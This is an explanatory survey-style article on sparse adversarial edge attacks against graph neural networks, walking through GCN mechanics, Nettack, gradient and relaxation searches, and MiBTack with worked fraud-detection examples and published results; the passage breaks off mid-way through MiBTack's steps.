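# Sparse adversarial attacks on graph neural networks

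## What is a sparse edge attack on a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as people who know each other, papers that cite each other, or accounts that exchange money. The model represents each item by combining its attributes with those of the items it is linked to, and bases its predictions on these representations. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields of application, including fraud detection, and describes GNNs as the default kind of model wherever data have relational structure.

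Because the model relies on links, anyone who can create or remove them can change its input for an item without changing the item's own attributes. In a sparse edge attack, the attacker adds or deletes only a few links, chosen to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### A graph of accounts and payments

A bank that wants to find fraudulent accounts can represent its accounts as a graph. Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts if money has passed between them. Each node has features, which are numbers describing the account, such as its age or usual payment size. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. Investigators have labelled some accounts as fraudulent or honest, and the model has to classify the rest.

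Two matrices store the accounts' edges and features. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per account, with a 1 where two accounts share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per account and one column per feature. Links help the classifier because linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, a property called homophily. For example, an account that deals mostly with fraudsters is more likely to be fraudulent.

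### How a graph convolutional network makes a prediction

Most attack research uses one simple GNN, the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its two-layer form is

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W1) W2)

The innermost step of the formula multiplies X by W1, a matrix of learned weights, to turn each account's features into a new list of numbers. Multiplying by Â then replaces each account's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear step. Multiplying by W2, the second weight matrix, converts each list into one score per class, and multiplying by Â again combines each account's scores with its neighbours'. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that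 add up to one for each account. Row v of Z holds the probabilities for account v.

An edge attack changes the matrix Â. To build Â, one adds a link from every account to itself, so that its own features count, then divides the entry for accounts u and v by √(d̃u d̃v), where d̃ is an account's degree plus one. A neighbour with hundreds of links therefore contributes less than a neighbour with two.

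Training adjusts W1 and W2 to fit the labelled nodes. Kipf and Welling used only 20 labelled nodes per class on their citation graphs, but the computation included the features and edges of every node, including test nodes. Researchers call this setting transductive, and it matters for the timing of an attack.

Each layer carries information across one edge, so two layers carry it across two. Suppose five accounts form a chain of payments, C–T–B–D–E, and the bank wants to classify T. The first layer adds D's features to B's list, and the second adds B's list to T's scores, so D affects T. E is three steps away, so it has no effect. Without ReLU, the square of Â gives each account's weight in T's scores: about 0.39 for T itself, 0.34 for C, 0.22 for B, 0.11 for D and exactly zero for E. C outweighs B because B has one more link.

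Deleting the payment between D and E lowers D's degree, which raises D's weight in T's scores from 0.11 to about 0.14, even though neither account is a neighbour of T. With W1 and W2 fixed, a change to an edge can affect T only if at least one end of the edge is within two hops of T. The same holds for most GCNs in practice. According to *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026), two layers remain the most common choice because the representations of different nodes tend to become too alike in deeper GCNs.

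### The attack as an optimisation problem

The target node is the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change. The classification margin is one measure of how far the model is from misclassifying this node. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the model gives a fraudulent account a probability of 0.8 for "fraudulent" and 0.2 for "honest", the margin is 0.6. The model misclassifies the node when the margin is negative.

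An edge flip means adding an edge that is absent or deleting one that is present, and each counts as one change. The budget, Δ, is the largest number of flips the attacker may make. For a target t, the attack is then the following problem:

minimise margin(t; A′, X) over all graphs A′, subject to Σ |Auv − A′uv| ≤ Δ

The sum runs over each pair of nodes once, and A′ must contain only zeros and ones. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, stated the problem in essentially this form, though they also let the attacker flip binary features and measured the gap between classes in log-probabilities. That gap crosses zero at the same point as the gap in probabilities, so the criterion for success is the same in both versions.

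Notation for the budget varies between papers. An edge between u and v appears twice in the adjacency matrix, once in u's row and once in v's, so *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) allows 2Δ changed entries for Δ edge flips. Comparing budgets across papers therefore requires checking whether each is given in edges or matrix entries.

The formula leaves out the condition that the right answer must stay the same. If a fraudster cuts all ties with accomplices and starts trading honestly, a model that then labels the fraudster "honest" is correct. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) included this condition in their definition in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. They could check it exactly in an artificial task, counting the separate pieces of a graph, because a simple traversal gives the true count. Real payment or citation graphs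 offer no such check, so there they instead allowed only a few flips, all close to the target. Much of the argument over how large Δ may be is about how well such a limit substitutes for the original condition.

Even with a small budget, an attacker has many possible changes to search. A graph of 2,810 nodes, the size of one common test graph, has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, each of which can be flipped. There are close to 8 trillion ways to choose two flips. If the attacker changes only the target's own edges, there are 2,809 single flips, which a computer can try one by one, and about 3.9 million pairs of flips.

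### Why the budget counts flips

Attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, usually change many pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the limit applies to the size of the change, such as the maximum deviation of any one pixel. As Zügner and colleagues pointed out, an entry of A cannot change by a small amount. It is either 0 or 1, so every flip changes it by 1. A cap on the size of each change would therefore forbid every flip if it were below 1 and permit every flip otherwise.

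The size of an attack on an unweighted graph is the number of entries it changes in A, known as the ℓ0 norm of the change. Adding up the squared changes, another common measure, gives the same number because each change has size one. Mafi and colleagues use this equality for flips of binary features, and the same arithmetic applies to edges. The equality fails when edges have weights, because an attacker can then make changes smaller than one. If A recorded payments between accounts, for example, an attacker could change many of the amounts slightly, much as with pixels in an image.

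The contrast with images is partly mathematical and partly a matter of habit, since attacks on images can also change only a few inputs. Dai and colleagues mention a 2017 attack on image classifiers that altered only a few pixels. In graphs, the number of edge flips also has a practical meaning, because each flip corresponds to something a person has to do, such as make a payment, accept a friend request or delete a link.

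A sparse edge attack adds or deletes few edges. "Few" can mean a small absolute number, a small number relative to the target's degree, or a small share of all edges in the graph. An attack can be sparse by one of these measures but not by another. In a graph of a bank's payments, for example, deleting one payment removes a tiny share of all edges but half the edges of an account that has two.

### What kind of attacker?

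Papers describe an attacker by a few choices, and results obtained under one set of choices often say little about another.

Attacks differ first in when the graph changes. In an evasion attack, the graph changes after the model has been trained, and the weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the graph changes before training, so the weights depend on the flips. Each candidate graph then requires a new training run, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. Poisoning also removes the two-hop limit, because a flip near a labelled node far from the target can change W1 and W2, which the model uses to classify every node. A bank that trains a model once and then scores new payments faces evasion. If it retrains every week on the full ledger, it also faces poisoning. Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning the more realistic case for transductive learning, where the nodes to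 be classified are already in the training graph.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. Dai and colleagues divide black-box attacks into three cases, in which the attacker sees the model's answers and confidence, sees only the answers, or cannot query the model on the nodes under attack. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, call the white-box assumption strong and often unrealistic. They prefer a grey-box setting, in which the attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a surrogate model and attacks that instead. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, study white-box attacks from the defender's perspective, to measure how a model holds up under the worst possible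 changes, whether or not a real attacker could find them.

A local attack targets a single node, while a global attack aims to reduce the model's accuracy across the whole graph. Geisler and colleagues compare the local attack to the usual attack on an image, where each example has its own budget. In a global attack all nodes share one budget, so the attacker also has to choose which nodes to use it on. The same two terms also describe limits on the attack. A local budget caps the number of edge flips at any one node, and a global budget caps the number in the whole graph. An attack can be subject to both limits.

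Finally, attacks differ in where they may flip edges. A direct attack flips edges at the target, as when a fraudster sends small payments to well-regarded accounts. An influencer attack flips edges only at other nodes, like the deletion of D–E in the chain above. Zügner and colleagues gave the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the classification of an account he doesn't control. They found influencer attacks possible but harder than direct attacks.

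### The first papers and their test graphs

Zügner and colleagues presented their paper at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2018 and described it as the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs with node features. Their search method, Nettack, is still a standard point of comparison. Dai and colleagues presented their paper at a machine-learning conference the same summer. Zügner and colleagues call it the second approach, published after their own, while Dai and colleagues call the two efforts parallel.

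The two papers covered different ground. For node classification, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete a single edge within two hops of the target and left the trained model fixed. They then tried every permitted deletion, to learn how much damage any method could do under that limit. On a citation graph called Cora, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.7%. They ran the same test on one day of transactions from an e-commerce business, a graph of about 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, and there accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.2%. Zügner and colleagues allowed additions as well as deletions and retrained the model afterwards, but on far smaller graphs:

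| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers and citations) | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer (papers and citations) | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs (political blogs and links) | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 |

The average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. These graphs come from publications dated 2000 to 2008. In the citation graphs, a typical node has so few edges that one flip changes its neighbourhood considerably. A budget set as a share of all edges can allow many flips. Mujkanovic and colleagues allow 5% in their global evasion attacks, which is about 400 flips on a graph the size of Cora-ML.

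Graphs with the same or similar names can also differ between papers. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected piece of each graph, whereas Kipf and Welling's Citeseer has 3,327 nodes. Kipf and Welling's Cora, with 2,708 nodes, is a different graph from Cora-ML.

Researchers still test mostly on small citation graphs, partly because attacks on larger graphs take so long to run. Ngo and colleagues used Cora and Citeseer in May 2026, and Mafi and colleagues used Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML in October. When Ngo and colleagues tried a citation graph of 169,343 nodes, which they say industry would still consider small, only three of their seven attack methods finished within the 120-hour limit.

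## Why can one or two edges change a prediction?

An attacker has the advantage against a GCN mainly because the model adds up neighbours' contributions without limiting the size of any one of them, so one very unusual neighbour can outweigh several ordinary ones. Before anyone had attacked a GNN, it wasn't obvious whether links would make it easier or harder to mislead. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that drawing on several nodes might make a prediction more robust, because an attacker has to outweigh all of them, but that a change at one node also spreads to others.

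### What each neighbour contributes

A GCN with one layer and no ReLU is enough to show the effect. The scores of a target t are then row t of ÂXW, where W has one column of learned weights per class. The margin between the correct class and a rival class is

margin(t) = Σ s_u / √((d_t + 1)(d_u + 1))

The sum runs over the target and its neighbours, and d_u is the degree of node u. The number s_u measures how strongly u's features favour the correct class over the rival class. It is the product of the features and the correct class's weights, minus the product of the features and the rival class's weights. A negative s_u favours the rival.

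Every term contains the same factor √(d_t + 1), which can't change the sign of the total, so whether the model is right depends on the sum of s_u / √(d_u + 1).

Suppose a bank's model correctly classifies an account as fraudulent. The account has s = 0.5 and two neighbours, both accomplices, each with s = 0.5 and four links. The fraudster sends a payment to an account that looks very honest, with s = −1.5. The table compares this with other changes, using rounded figures.

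| Change | Target's own term | Accomplices | New neighbour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.447 | – | 0.736 |
| Delete the link to one accomplice | 0.354 | 0.224 | – | 0.577 |
| Add an honest-looking account that had 1 link | 0.250 | 0.447 | −0.866 | −0.169 |
| Add an honest-looking account that had 23 links | 0.250 | 0.447 | −0.300 | 0.397 |

One payment to the account with a single earlier link turns the sum negative, so the model labels the fraudster honest. The same payment to an account with 23 earlier links does not change the label, because the account's higher degree reduces its contribution to the sum. In this example, the attack works only if the honest-looking account had at most two earlier links.

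A target with few edges is also easier to attack, because there is less evidence to outweigh. If the fraudster had ten such accomplices instead of two, the sum would start at 2.387, and changing the prediction would take three payments to accounts with one earlier link.

An influencer attack, in which the attacker links the honest-looking account to one of the accomplices instead of the target, has a weaker effect. The one-layer sum hardly changes, because the accomplice's degree rises to five and its contribution falls only from 0.224 to 0.204. In a two-layer GCN, the accomplice also passes on some of the honest-looking account's evidence. Without ReLU, that account has a weight of about 0.06 in the target's scores, compared with 0.17 if the attacker links it directly to the target.

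### No limit on a single contribution

The honest-looking account in the example has evidence three times as strong as an accomplice's, but the formula sets no limit on that strength. A single new neighbour with s = −4.2 would outweigh all ten accomplices.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, described this weakness using the breakdown point, a statistical measure of the smallest share of bad inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. An average has the lowest possible breakdown point, because one infinite value makes it infinite. The same is true of the GCN's weighted sum. If the target combines n nodes, counting itself, adding one bad node is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/(n + 1), or one quarter for the account with two accomplices. A median has a breakdown point of one half, since a few extreme values barely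 move the middle one. When Chen and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a median, the GCN became harder to attack, which supports their explanation and suggests a defence.

However, the breakdown point doesn't measure how many flips an attack needs. The account with ten accomplices has a lower breakdown point (1/12) than the account with two (1/4), yet it takes more flips to mislead. The measure assumes that the attacker can find a neighbour with evidence of any strength, but real nodes have limited features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a sufficiently different node is enough in practice.

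### Why adding edges works better than deleting them

Deleting an edge can only remove existing evidence. If the target and all its neighbours favour the correct class, no set of deletions can make the sum negative. Deleting the edges to both accomplices still leaves the sum at 0.5. Deletion can work when the target or a neighbour already favours the wrong class. Had the fraudulent account's own features looked honest, with s = −0.5, the sum would have started at 0.158, and deleting the edge to one accomplice would have lowered it to −0.130.

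The attacker also has many more additions than deletions to choose from. The version of Cora that Chen and colleagues used has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so an average node has about four edges to delete and almost 2,500 nodes to link to. The attacker can pick the most damaging of these links.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference by brute force. They trained a two-layer GCN, kept its weights fixed, and tried every possible single flip at every node:

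| Allowed change | Cora: nodes whose predicted class changed | Citeseer: nodes whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Add one edge | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| Delete one edge | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| Either | 79.57% | 84.66% |

Allowing deletions as well as additions made no difference, so a node that resisted every addition also resisted every deletion. The deletion figures fit the roughly ten-point drop in accuracy that Dai and colleagues found on Cora.

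These percentages somewhat overstate the damage. Chen and colleagues counted any change of predicted class, which appears to include nodes the model had already misclassified. Their GCN was right on only about 71% of test nodes in Citeseer, so the 84.66% of predictions that changed can't all have been new errors. Still, the gap between additions and deletions is too large for this to explain. The attack also succeeded on some well-protected nodes. On Cora, one added edge changed the prediction for a node of degree 12 (counting its self-link) whose whole two-hop neighbourhood belonged to its own class.

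Attack methods that can either add or remove edges nearly always add them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, let Nettack add or remove one edge per target on five graphs. Of the 587 effective changes it found, 586 were additions. The pattern isn't specific to Nettack or to attacks on single nodes. Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, attacked whole graphs after training, using three kinds of GNN, and found that adding edges between classes did more harm than removing edges within them.

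### Why attacks link unlike nodes

On a homophilous graph, a GCN learns to treat a neighbour's features as evidence about the target's class. An attacker can exploit this by linking the target to nodes from other classes, which usually have a negative s.

Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model, a two-layer GNN without ReLU that averages over neighbours. They assumed that each node's features are a noisy indicator of its class and that every node has the same mix of classes among its neighbours. On a homophilous graph, a single flip at the target then lowers its margin only if it reduces homophily, either by adding an edge to a node of another class or by removing an edge to a node of the same class. The proof also shows that flips at the target do more damage than flips further away.

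Nettack's flips matched the theorem. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, a larger citation graph, between 74% and 80% of edges join nodes of the same class, and every effective flip in the one-flip test reduced homophily. But Zhu and colleagues note that many flips that reduce homophily do no harm. The payment to the account with 23 links, for example, reduces homophily without changing the prediction.

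The number of changed edges is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an attack with a method that removes unimportant edges to help a GCN learn. When both changed the same share of edges, the GCN was far more accurate after the helpful changes than after the attack.

Testa, Battiloro and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a related result without using class labels. They derived an upper bound on how far the output of a one-layer GCN can move when a few edges change. Each changed edge adds a term to the bound, and in a graph made of dense clusters the largest terms come from edges between clusters. They also trained a GCN to classify small artificial graphs of three clusters each. Changing up to 12% of the edges hardly affected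 accuracy if the edges lay within clusters, but accuracy fell quickly if they ran between clusters. This experiment is weaker evidence than the bound because each graph's label depended on how many edges ran between its clusters, so changing those edges could change the correct label as well as the model's prediction.

### Edge flips and feature flips

An attacker who can edit the target's features can attack without changing its links. In the worked example, this attacker can change only the target's own s, and would have to lower it from 0.5 to below −0.77 to get the same result as one payment. If the features record which words a paper contains, flipping one feature adds or removes one word, whereas adding an edge brings in all the features of a node the attacker chooses.

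Mafi and colleagues recently tested the effect of flipping words in a target node's own features. They used 40 test nodes per graph that a two-layer GCN had classified correctly. Cora has 1,433 words to choose from.

| Attack on the target's features | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | Citeseer, 1 flip | Citeseer, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack (their own method) | 13.0% | 23.0% | 8.5% | 19.5% |
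| Nettack | 8.0% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |

Five feature flips on Cora thus misled the model on about a fifth of the targets, whereas one edge changed the prediction for almost four fifths of all nodes in the test by Chen and colleagues. The two tests weren't matched. Chen and colleagues tried every edge and counted every node, while Mafi and colleagues used faster, approximate methods to choose which words to flip and attacked only nodes that the model had got right. The teams also used different versions of Cora, and Mafi and colleagues didn't test edge attacks. The difference is in the direction we would expect from the sum, but the ratio between the figures means little.

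High-degree nodes can matter more when an attack changes features instead of edges. Mafi and colleagues showed that, for a simplified GCN, the most disruptive feature change across a whole graph alters each node in proportion to the square root of its degree plus one. A well-connected node passes its altered features to many others. Reaching many other nodes doesn't help an edge attack on one target, where a low-degree node is more useful because the GCN scales its contribution down less.

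### Where the explanation is weaker

The worked example has few neighbours, strong homophily and fixed weights that depend only on degree. Changing any of these changes the result.

In a dense graph the attacker has more evidence to outweigh, but the attack can take fewer extra edges than the target's degree suggests. FB100, a graph of Facebook friendships that Zhu and colleagues used, has an average degree of about 77. If the fraudulent account had 77 accomplices with four links each, the attack would take 20 payments. But in a dense graph the accomplices would have many links too. With 77 links, each accomplice would contribute so little that six payments to accounts with one earlier link would be enough. The attack then depends on finding such poorly connected nodes, as Nettack did on FB100, where it almost always chose nodes with only one or two edges.

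A model can also give more weight to the target's own features, which an edge flip doesn't change. With a plain average instead of the GCN's weights, the target and its two original neighbours, at 0.5 each, and the new neighbour, at −1.5, average exactly zero. If the target's own features count for half of the total instead of a quarter, the result is 0.167 and the prediction doesn't change. APPNP, a GNN from 2018, does something similar. It first predicts from each node's own features, then repeatedly averages the predictions over neighbours, mixing some of the original prediction back in at each step. Zhu and colleagues proved for their simplified model that, on a homophilous graph, a harmful flip does less damage when the node's own features get more than their ordinary share of the weight.

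They also tested several real models. Nettack, using a GCN-like surrogate, could flip as many edges as each target node had. The researchers then retrained every model on the changed graph. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the target nodes before and after the attack. Snap is a graph of patents.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 → 18.3 | 72.8 → 20.6 | 56.1 → 0.0 | 30.6 → 2.2 |
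| GAT (attention) | 84.4 → 13.9 | 70.0 → 8.9 | 60.6 → 0.6 | 30.6 → 3.9 |
| GraphSAGE (separate weights for own features) | 82.2 → 36.7 | 70.6 → 31.7 | 60.0 → 33.9 | 24.4 → 16.7 |
| GPR-GNN (learned weight for each distance) | 82.2 → 21.7 | 67.8 → 24.4 | 56.7 → 2.8 | 27.8 → 4.4 |
| APPNP (own prediction mixed back in) | 72.2 → 58.3 | 68.3 → 56.1 | 58.9 → 36.7 | 28.3 → 25.0 |

APPNP lost much less than the GCN, although on Cora it started about ten points lower. GPR-GNN also keeps a node's own features separate, but it did hardly better than the GCN. A separate path for those features evidently isn't enough if the model still relies mostly on neighbours. Because Nettack chose its flips for a GCN-like model, the figures may overstate the robustness of models that work differently. They also aren't evidence that a few edges suffice on a dense graph, because the budget on FB100 averaged dozens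 of flips per target.

Attention doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A graph attention network (GAT) computes a score for each neighbour from its features and the target's, and a softmax turns the scores into weights, so the model could learn to give little weight to a neighbour that doesn't fit. In the plain-average example, the prediction doesn't change if the new neighbour gets less than a quarter of the total weight, which is its equal share. But ordinary training doesn't specifically teach the model to reduce the weight of neighbours that an attacker has picked, and GAT did slightly worse than the GCN on Cora and Citeseer.

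Linking a target to unlike nodes can fail as an attack when homophily is low, meaning that most edges join nodes of different classes. In a two-layer model, a new neighbour also brings in features from its own neighbours. When homophily is low, a well-connected node of the target's own class therefore brings in mostly evidence for other classes, and linking to it can hurt the target's prediction. Zhu and colleagues proved that this happens only when both nodes have enough edges. For example, with five classes and a target of degree 10, the other node needs at least seven edges.

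Nettack chose poorly connected nodes, so this exceptional case did not arise on FB100 or Snap. Even so, only 50% of its effective flips on FB100 and 65% on Snap linked nodes with different true classes. When Zhu and colleagues used the GCN's predicted classes instead, the figure was 100% on both graphs. The sign of s depends on what the model has learned about a node's features, so a node that the model misclassifies can help the attacker even if it truly belongs to the target's class.

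## How are the edges found for one target, and how few are enough?

If an attacker may flip only one or two of the target's edges, a computer can try every possibility. With a larger budget, there are soon too many combinations to search. The times below are for a single target on Cora-ML, assuming a computer checks a million changed graphs per second.

| Flips at the target | Combinations | Search time |
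|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,809 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 3.9 million | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 3.7 billion | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2.6 trillion | 30 days |
| 5 | 1.5 quadrillion | 46 years |

Almost all of these combinations involve additions. A node with six edges has only 64 possible sets of deletions, counting the empty one, so an attacker who can only delete edges could check them all.

An exhaustive search also shows how many flips a target needs. If none of the 2,809 single flips works, the target needs at least two. In the brute-force test by Chen and colleagues, about a fifth of the nodes in Cora needed at least two. When a faster, approximate method fails, the target may be robust, or the method may have missed an attack.

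### How Nettack searches

Nettack (Zügner et al., 2018) chooses edge flips one at a time instead of searching over combinations of flips. It also avoids retraining the GCN for every candidate graph, which a poisoning attack would otherwise require.

The attacker first trains a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without ReLU, once on the original graph. Without ReLU, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores are Â²XW. The attacker then keeps W fixed. Edges don't affect XW, so every node has a fixed list of class scores. The target's own scores are a sum of these lists, weighted by the target's row of Â², and an edge flip changes only these weights.

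For each candidate flip, Nettack computes the target's new scores and uses them to calculate its margin. It can skip the softmax, which shifts all of a node's log-probabilities by the same amount and so doesn't change the difference between two classes.

Recomputing Â² from scratch for every candidate would be slow. But each entry has a simple form:

[Â²]tv = (1 / √(d̃t d̃v)) Σk ãtk ãkv / d̃k

Here d̃ is a node's degree plus one, and ã is 1 if two nodes share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Each non-zero term in the sum is a two-step route from t to v through some node k, where staying in place counts as a step. Flipping the edge between nodes m and n changes only the terms for k = m and k = n. Nettack subtracts the old values of those two terms, adds the new ones and rescales the result using the new degrees. The amount of computation per entry does not depend on the size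 of the graph.

This explains why deleting the payment between D and E in the chain C–T–B–D–E raised D's weight in T's scores. The only two-step route from T to D goes through B, so the sum for that pair stays at 1/3. The only value that changes is D's degree plus one, which falls from 3 to 2, so the weight rises from 1/(3√9) to 1/(3√6).

After scoring all the candidates, Nettack makes the best flip and repeats the process on the changed graph until it has used up the budget. It discards flips that would visibly alter the graph's degree distribution. A direct attack with a budget of eight flips on Cora-ML takes about 22,500 evaluations. Nettack can also change features, scoring them in a similar way and making whichever change helps most.

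This kind of search is called greedy, and it can use more flips than necessary because it chooses each one only for its immediate effect. Suppose the model puts a node in class A, with a lead of 1.0 over class B and 1.2 over class C. The best flip in favour of B would cut the lead over B by 0.6, and each later one by 0.25. Each flip in favour of C would cut the lead over C by 0.65. Assume that a flip in favour of one class leaves the lead over the other unchanged. A greedy search starts with B, because that lowers the margin to 0.4 rather than 0.55. It then needs two more flips to mislead the model, although two flips in favour of C would have been enough.

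### How well Nettack's changes work

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on 40 targets in each of five random splits of the data, all of which the surrogate had classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and the researchers chose the other 20 at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two. After each attack, they trained an ordinary GCN on the changed graph, so the test measured poisoning of a model that the attacker had never used. In the influencer attack, Nettack could make changes only at five randomly chosen neighbours of the target.

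The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN classified correctly. Without an attack, this share is below 100% because the GCN doesn't always agree with the surrogate.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient method, direct | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random links to other classes, direct | 61% | 60% | 36% |
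| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The direct attack misled nearly every target, but the budget was large relative to the target's degree. A node with two edges could get four new neighbours. Even random links to nodes of other classes misled the GCN on many targets under this budget, and on PolBlogs they did more damage than the gradient method.

The budget also covered feature changes, so edges may not account for the whole drop. Zügner and colleagues tested edge changes alone on DeepWalk, an older method that represents nodes using random walks and ignores their features. Its accuracy on the Cora-ML targets fell from 82% to 2%. Combined edge and feature changes misled the surrogate after about three changes on average.

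Nettack also worked on targets with many edges:

| Target's degree | Correct before the attack | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6–10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21–100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| 100 or more | 100% | 5.0% |

The budget behind these figures grew with the target's degree. An attacker could make 102 changes for a node with 100 edges, so the figures don't show that a few edges can mislead the model about a well-connected node. With small fixed budgets, Ngo and colleagues found that attacks misled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets. They also point out that choosing targets by margin and at random, as Zügner and colleagues did, can underrepresent high-degree nodes. Many later papers chose targets the same way, which probably made attacks look stronger than they were.

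### Why gradients can point to the wrong edge

The gradient method in the first Nettack table estimates the effect of every flip at once by calculating how fast the margin would change if each entry of A moved slightly from its current value. But a flip moves the entry all the way from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, and the rate can change in between.

Suppose the fraudulent account with two accomplices can send a payment to one of two honest-looking accounts. Account P has s = −1.5 and one earlier link, while account Q has much stronger evidence, s = −4.5, but 23 earlier links.

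| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution estimated from the gradient | −1.5/√2 = −1.06 | −4.5/√24 = −0.92 |
| Contribution of a full link | −1.5/√3 = −0.87 | −4.5/√25 = −0.90 |

The gradient ranks P higher, although Q does slightly more damage. The estimate ignores that the new link raises the other account's degree, which matters much more for an account with one link than for one with 23. The estimate is therefore least accurate for poorly connected nodes, which are often the best ones for an attacker to link to.

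Zügner and colleagues found that many gradients were poor estimates of the actual change in the surrogate's scores. Some even had the wrong sign, so a flip that looked helpful would have hurt the attack. On Cora-ML and Citeseer, the gradient method still did almost as well as Nettack, perhaps because a large budget leaves room for poor choices. The gap was much larger on PolBlogs.

### Attacks with a single edge

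Gradients can still be enough to find one damaging edge. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) mostly studied attackers who edit one node's features, but they also tested attacks that flip a single edge. The attacker knows the trained model and leaves its weights fixed. The method adds missing edges to the graph with a weight of zero so that it can consider them too. It then computes the gradient with respect to every edge weight and flips the edge with the most promising gradient.

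In the restricted version, the attacker controls one randomly chosen node and can flip only an edge at that node. In the other, the attacker can flip any edge in the graph. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on the test nodes.

| Graph | No attack | One edge at a random node | One edge anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.5% | 70.5% | 29.7% |
| Citeseer | 68.5% | 48.2% | 11.9% |
| Pubmed | 78.5% | 59.7% | 15.3% |
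| Twitter | 89.1% | 82.7% | 82.0% |

Being free to choose the edge makes the attack much stronger on the citation graphs. When the attack could choose any one edge for each target, the GCN lost about 63% of its correct predictions on Cora and at least 80% on Citeseer and Pubmed. These results are close to those of the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues, although the gradient method may have missed some attacks.

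The Twitter graph, where the task is to recognise hateful users, was much harder to attack. Its nodes have 45.6 edges on average, compared with fewer than five in the citation graphs, and a one-edge attack made only about 8% of the model's correct predictions wrong. The number of edges per node may not be the whole explanation, because this is also the only social network in the test and it has different features and only two classes.

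An attacker free to choose the edge could also often decide which wrong class the GCN would predict. This worked on 59.4% of test nodes in Cora, 78.7% in Citeseer and 80.1% in Pubmed.

The results varied widely between types of GNN. On Cora, the same attack cut GraphSAGE's accuracy from 78.7% to 48.9%, but GAT's only from 78.2% to 67.8%. GAT may be less robust than this result suggests. Its attention weights change with the edges, so the gradient at edge weight zero may be an especially poor guide to the effect of adding a full edge. GAT had no such advantage on Cora in the Nettack test by Zhu and colleagues.

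### Searching with fractional edges

An attacker can also search for several flips together by temporarily allowing fractional edge weights, a technique called relaxation. Each possible flip at the target gets a number δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.3, an absent edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.7. The margin then changes smoothly with δ, so the attacker can lower it by gradient descent, recalculating the gradient after each small step.

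A step can push some numbers outside the range from 0 to 1 or use more flips than the budget allows, so after each step the method moves δ back to permitted values. This is called projection. Xu and colleagues applied this combination, projected gradient descent, to edge attacks in 2019. Unlike a greedy search, it can reduce the weight of a flip that looked good early on and use the budget elsewhere. At the end, the attacker has to round each fractional edge to a full edge or none, and a set of fractions that misled the model may then stop working.

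The method still needs a budget in advance. If the budget is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attacker makes unnecessary changes. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024; first presented at a 2023 conference) introduces MiBTack, which looks for the smallest number of flips that makes the margin negative, instead of minimising the margin within a fixed budget. It is a white-box attack that changes only the target's own edges.

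### How MiBTack adjusts the budget

MiBTack starts with a budget of one flip and repeats four steps:

1. It takes a gradient step on δ to lower the margin.
2. It projects δ so that at most Δ entries are above zero. To do this, it subtracts the (Δ + 1)-th largest entry from all of them and sets negative results to zero.
3. It turns every entry above zero into a full flip and checks whether the model misclassifies the target on the resulting graph.
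4. If the attack succeeds, it lowers the budget by one flip or 10%, whichever is more. If the attack fails, it raises the budget by the same rule.

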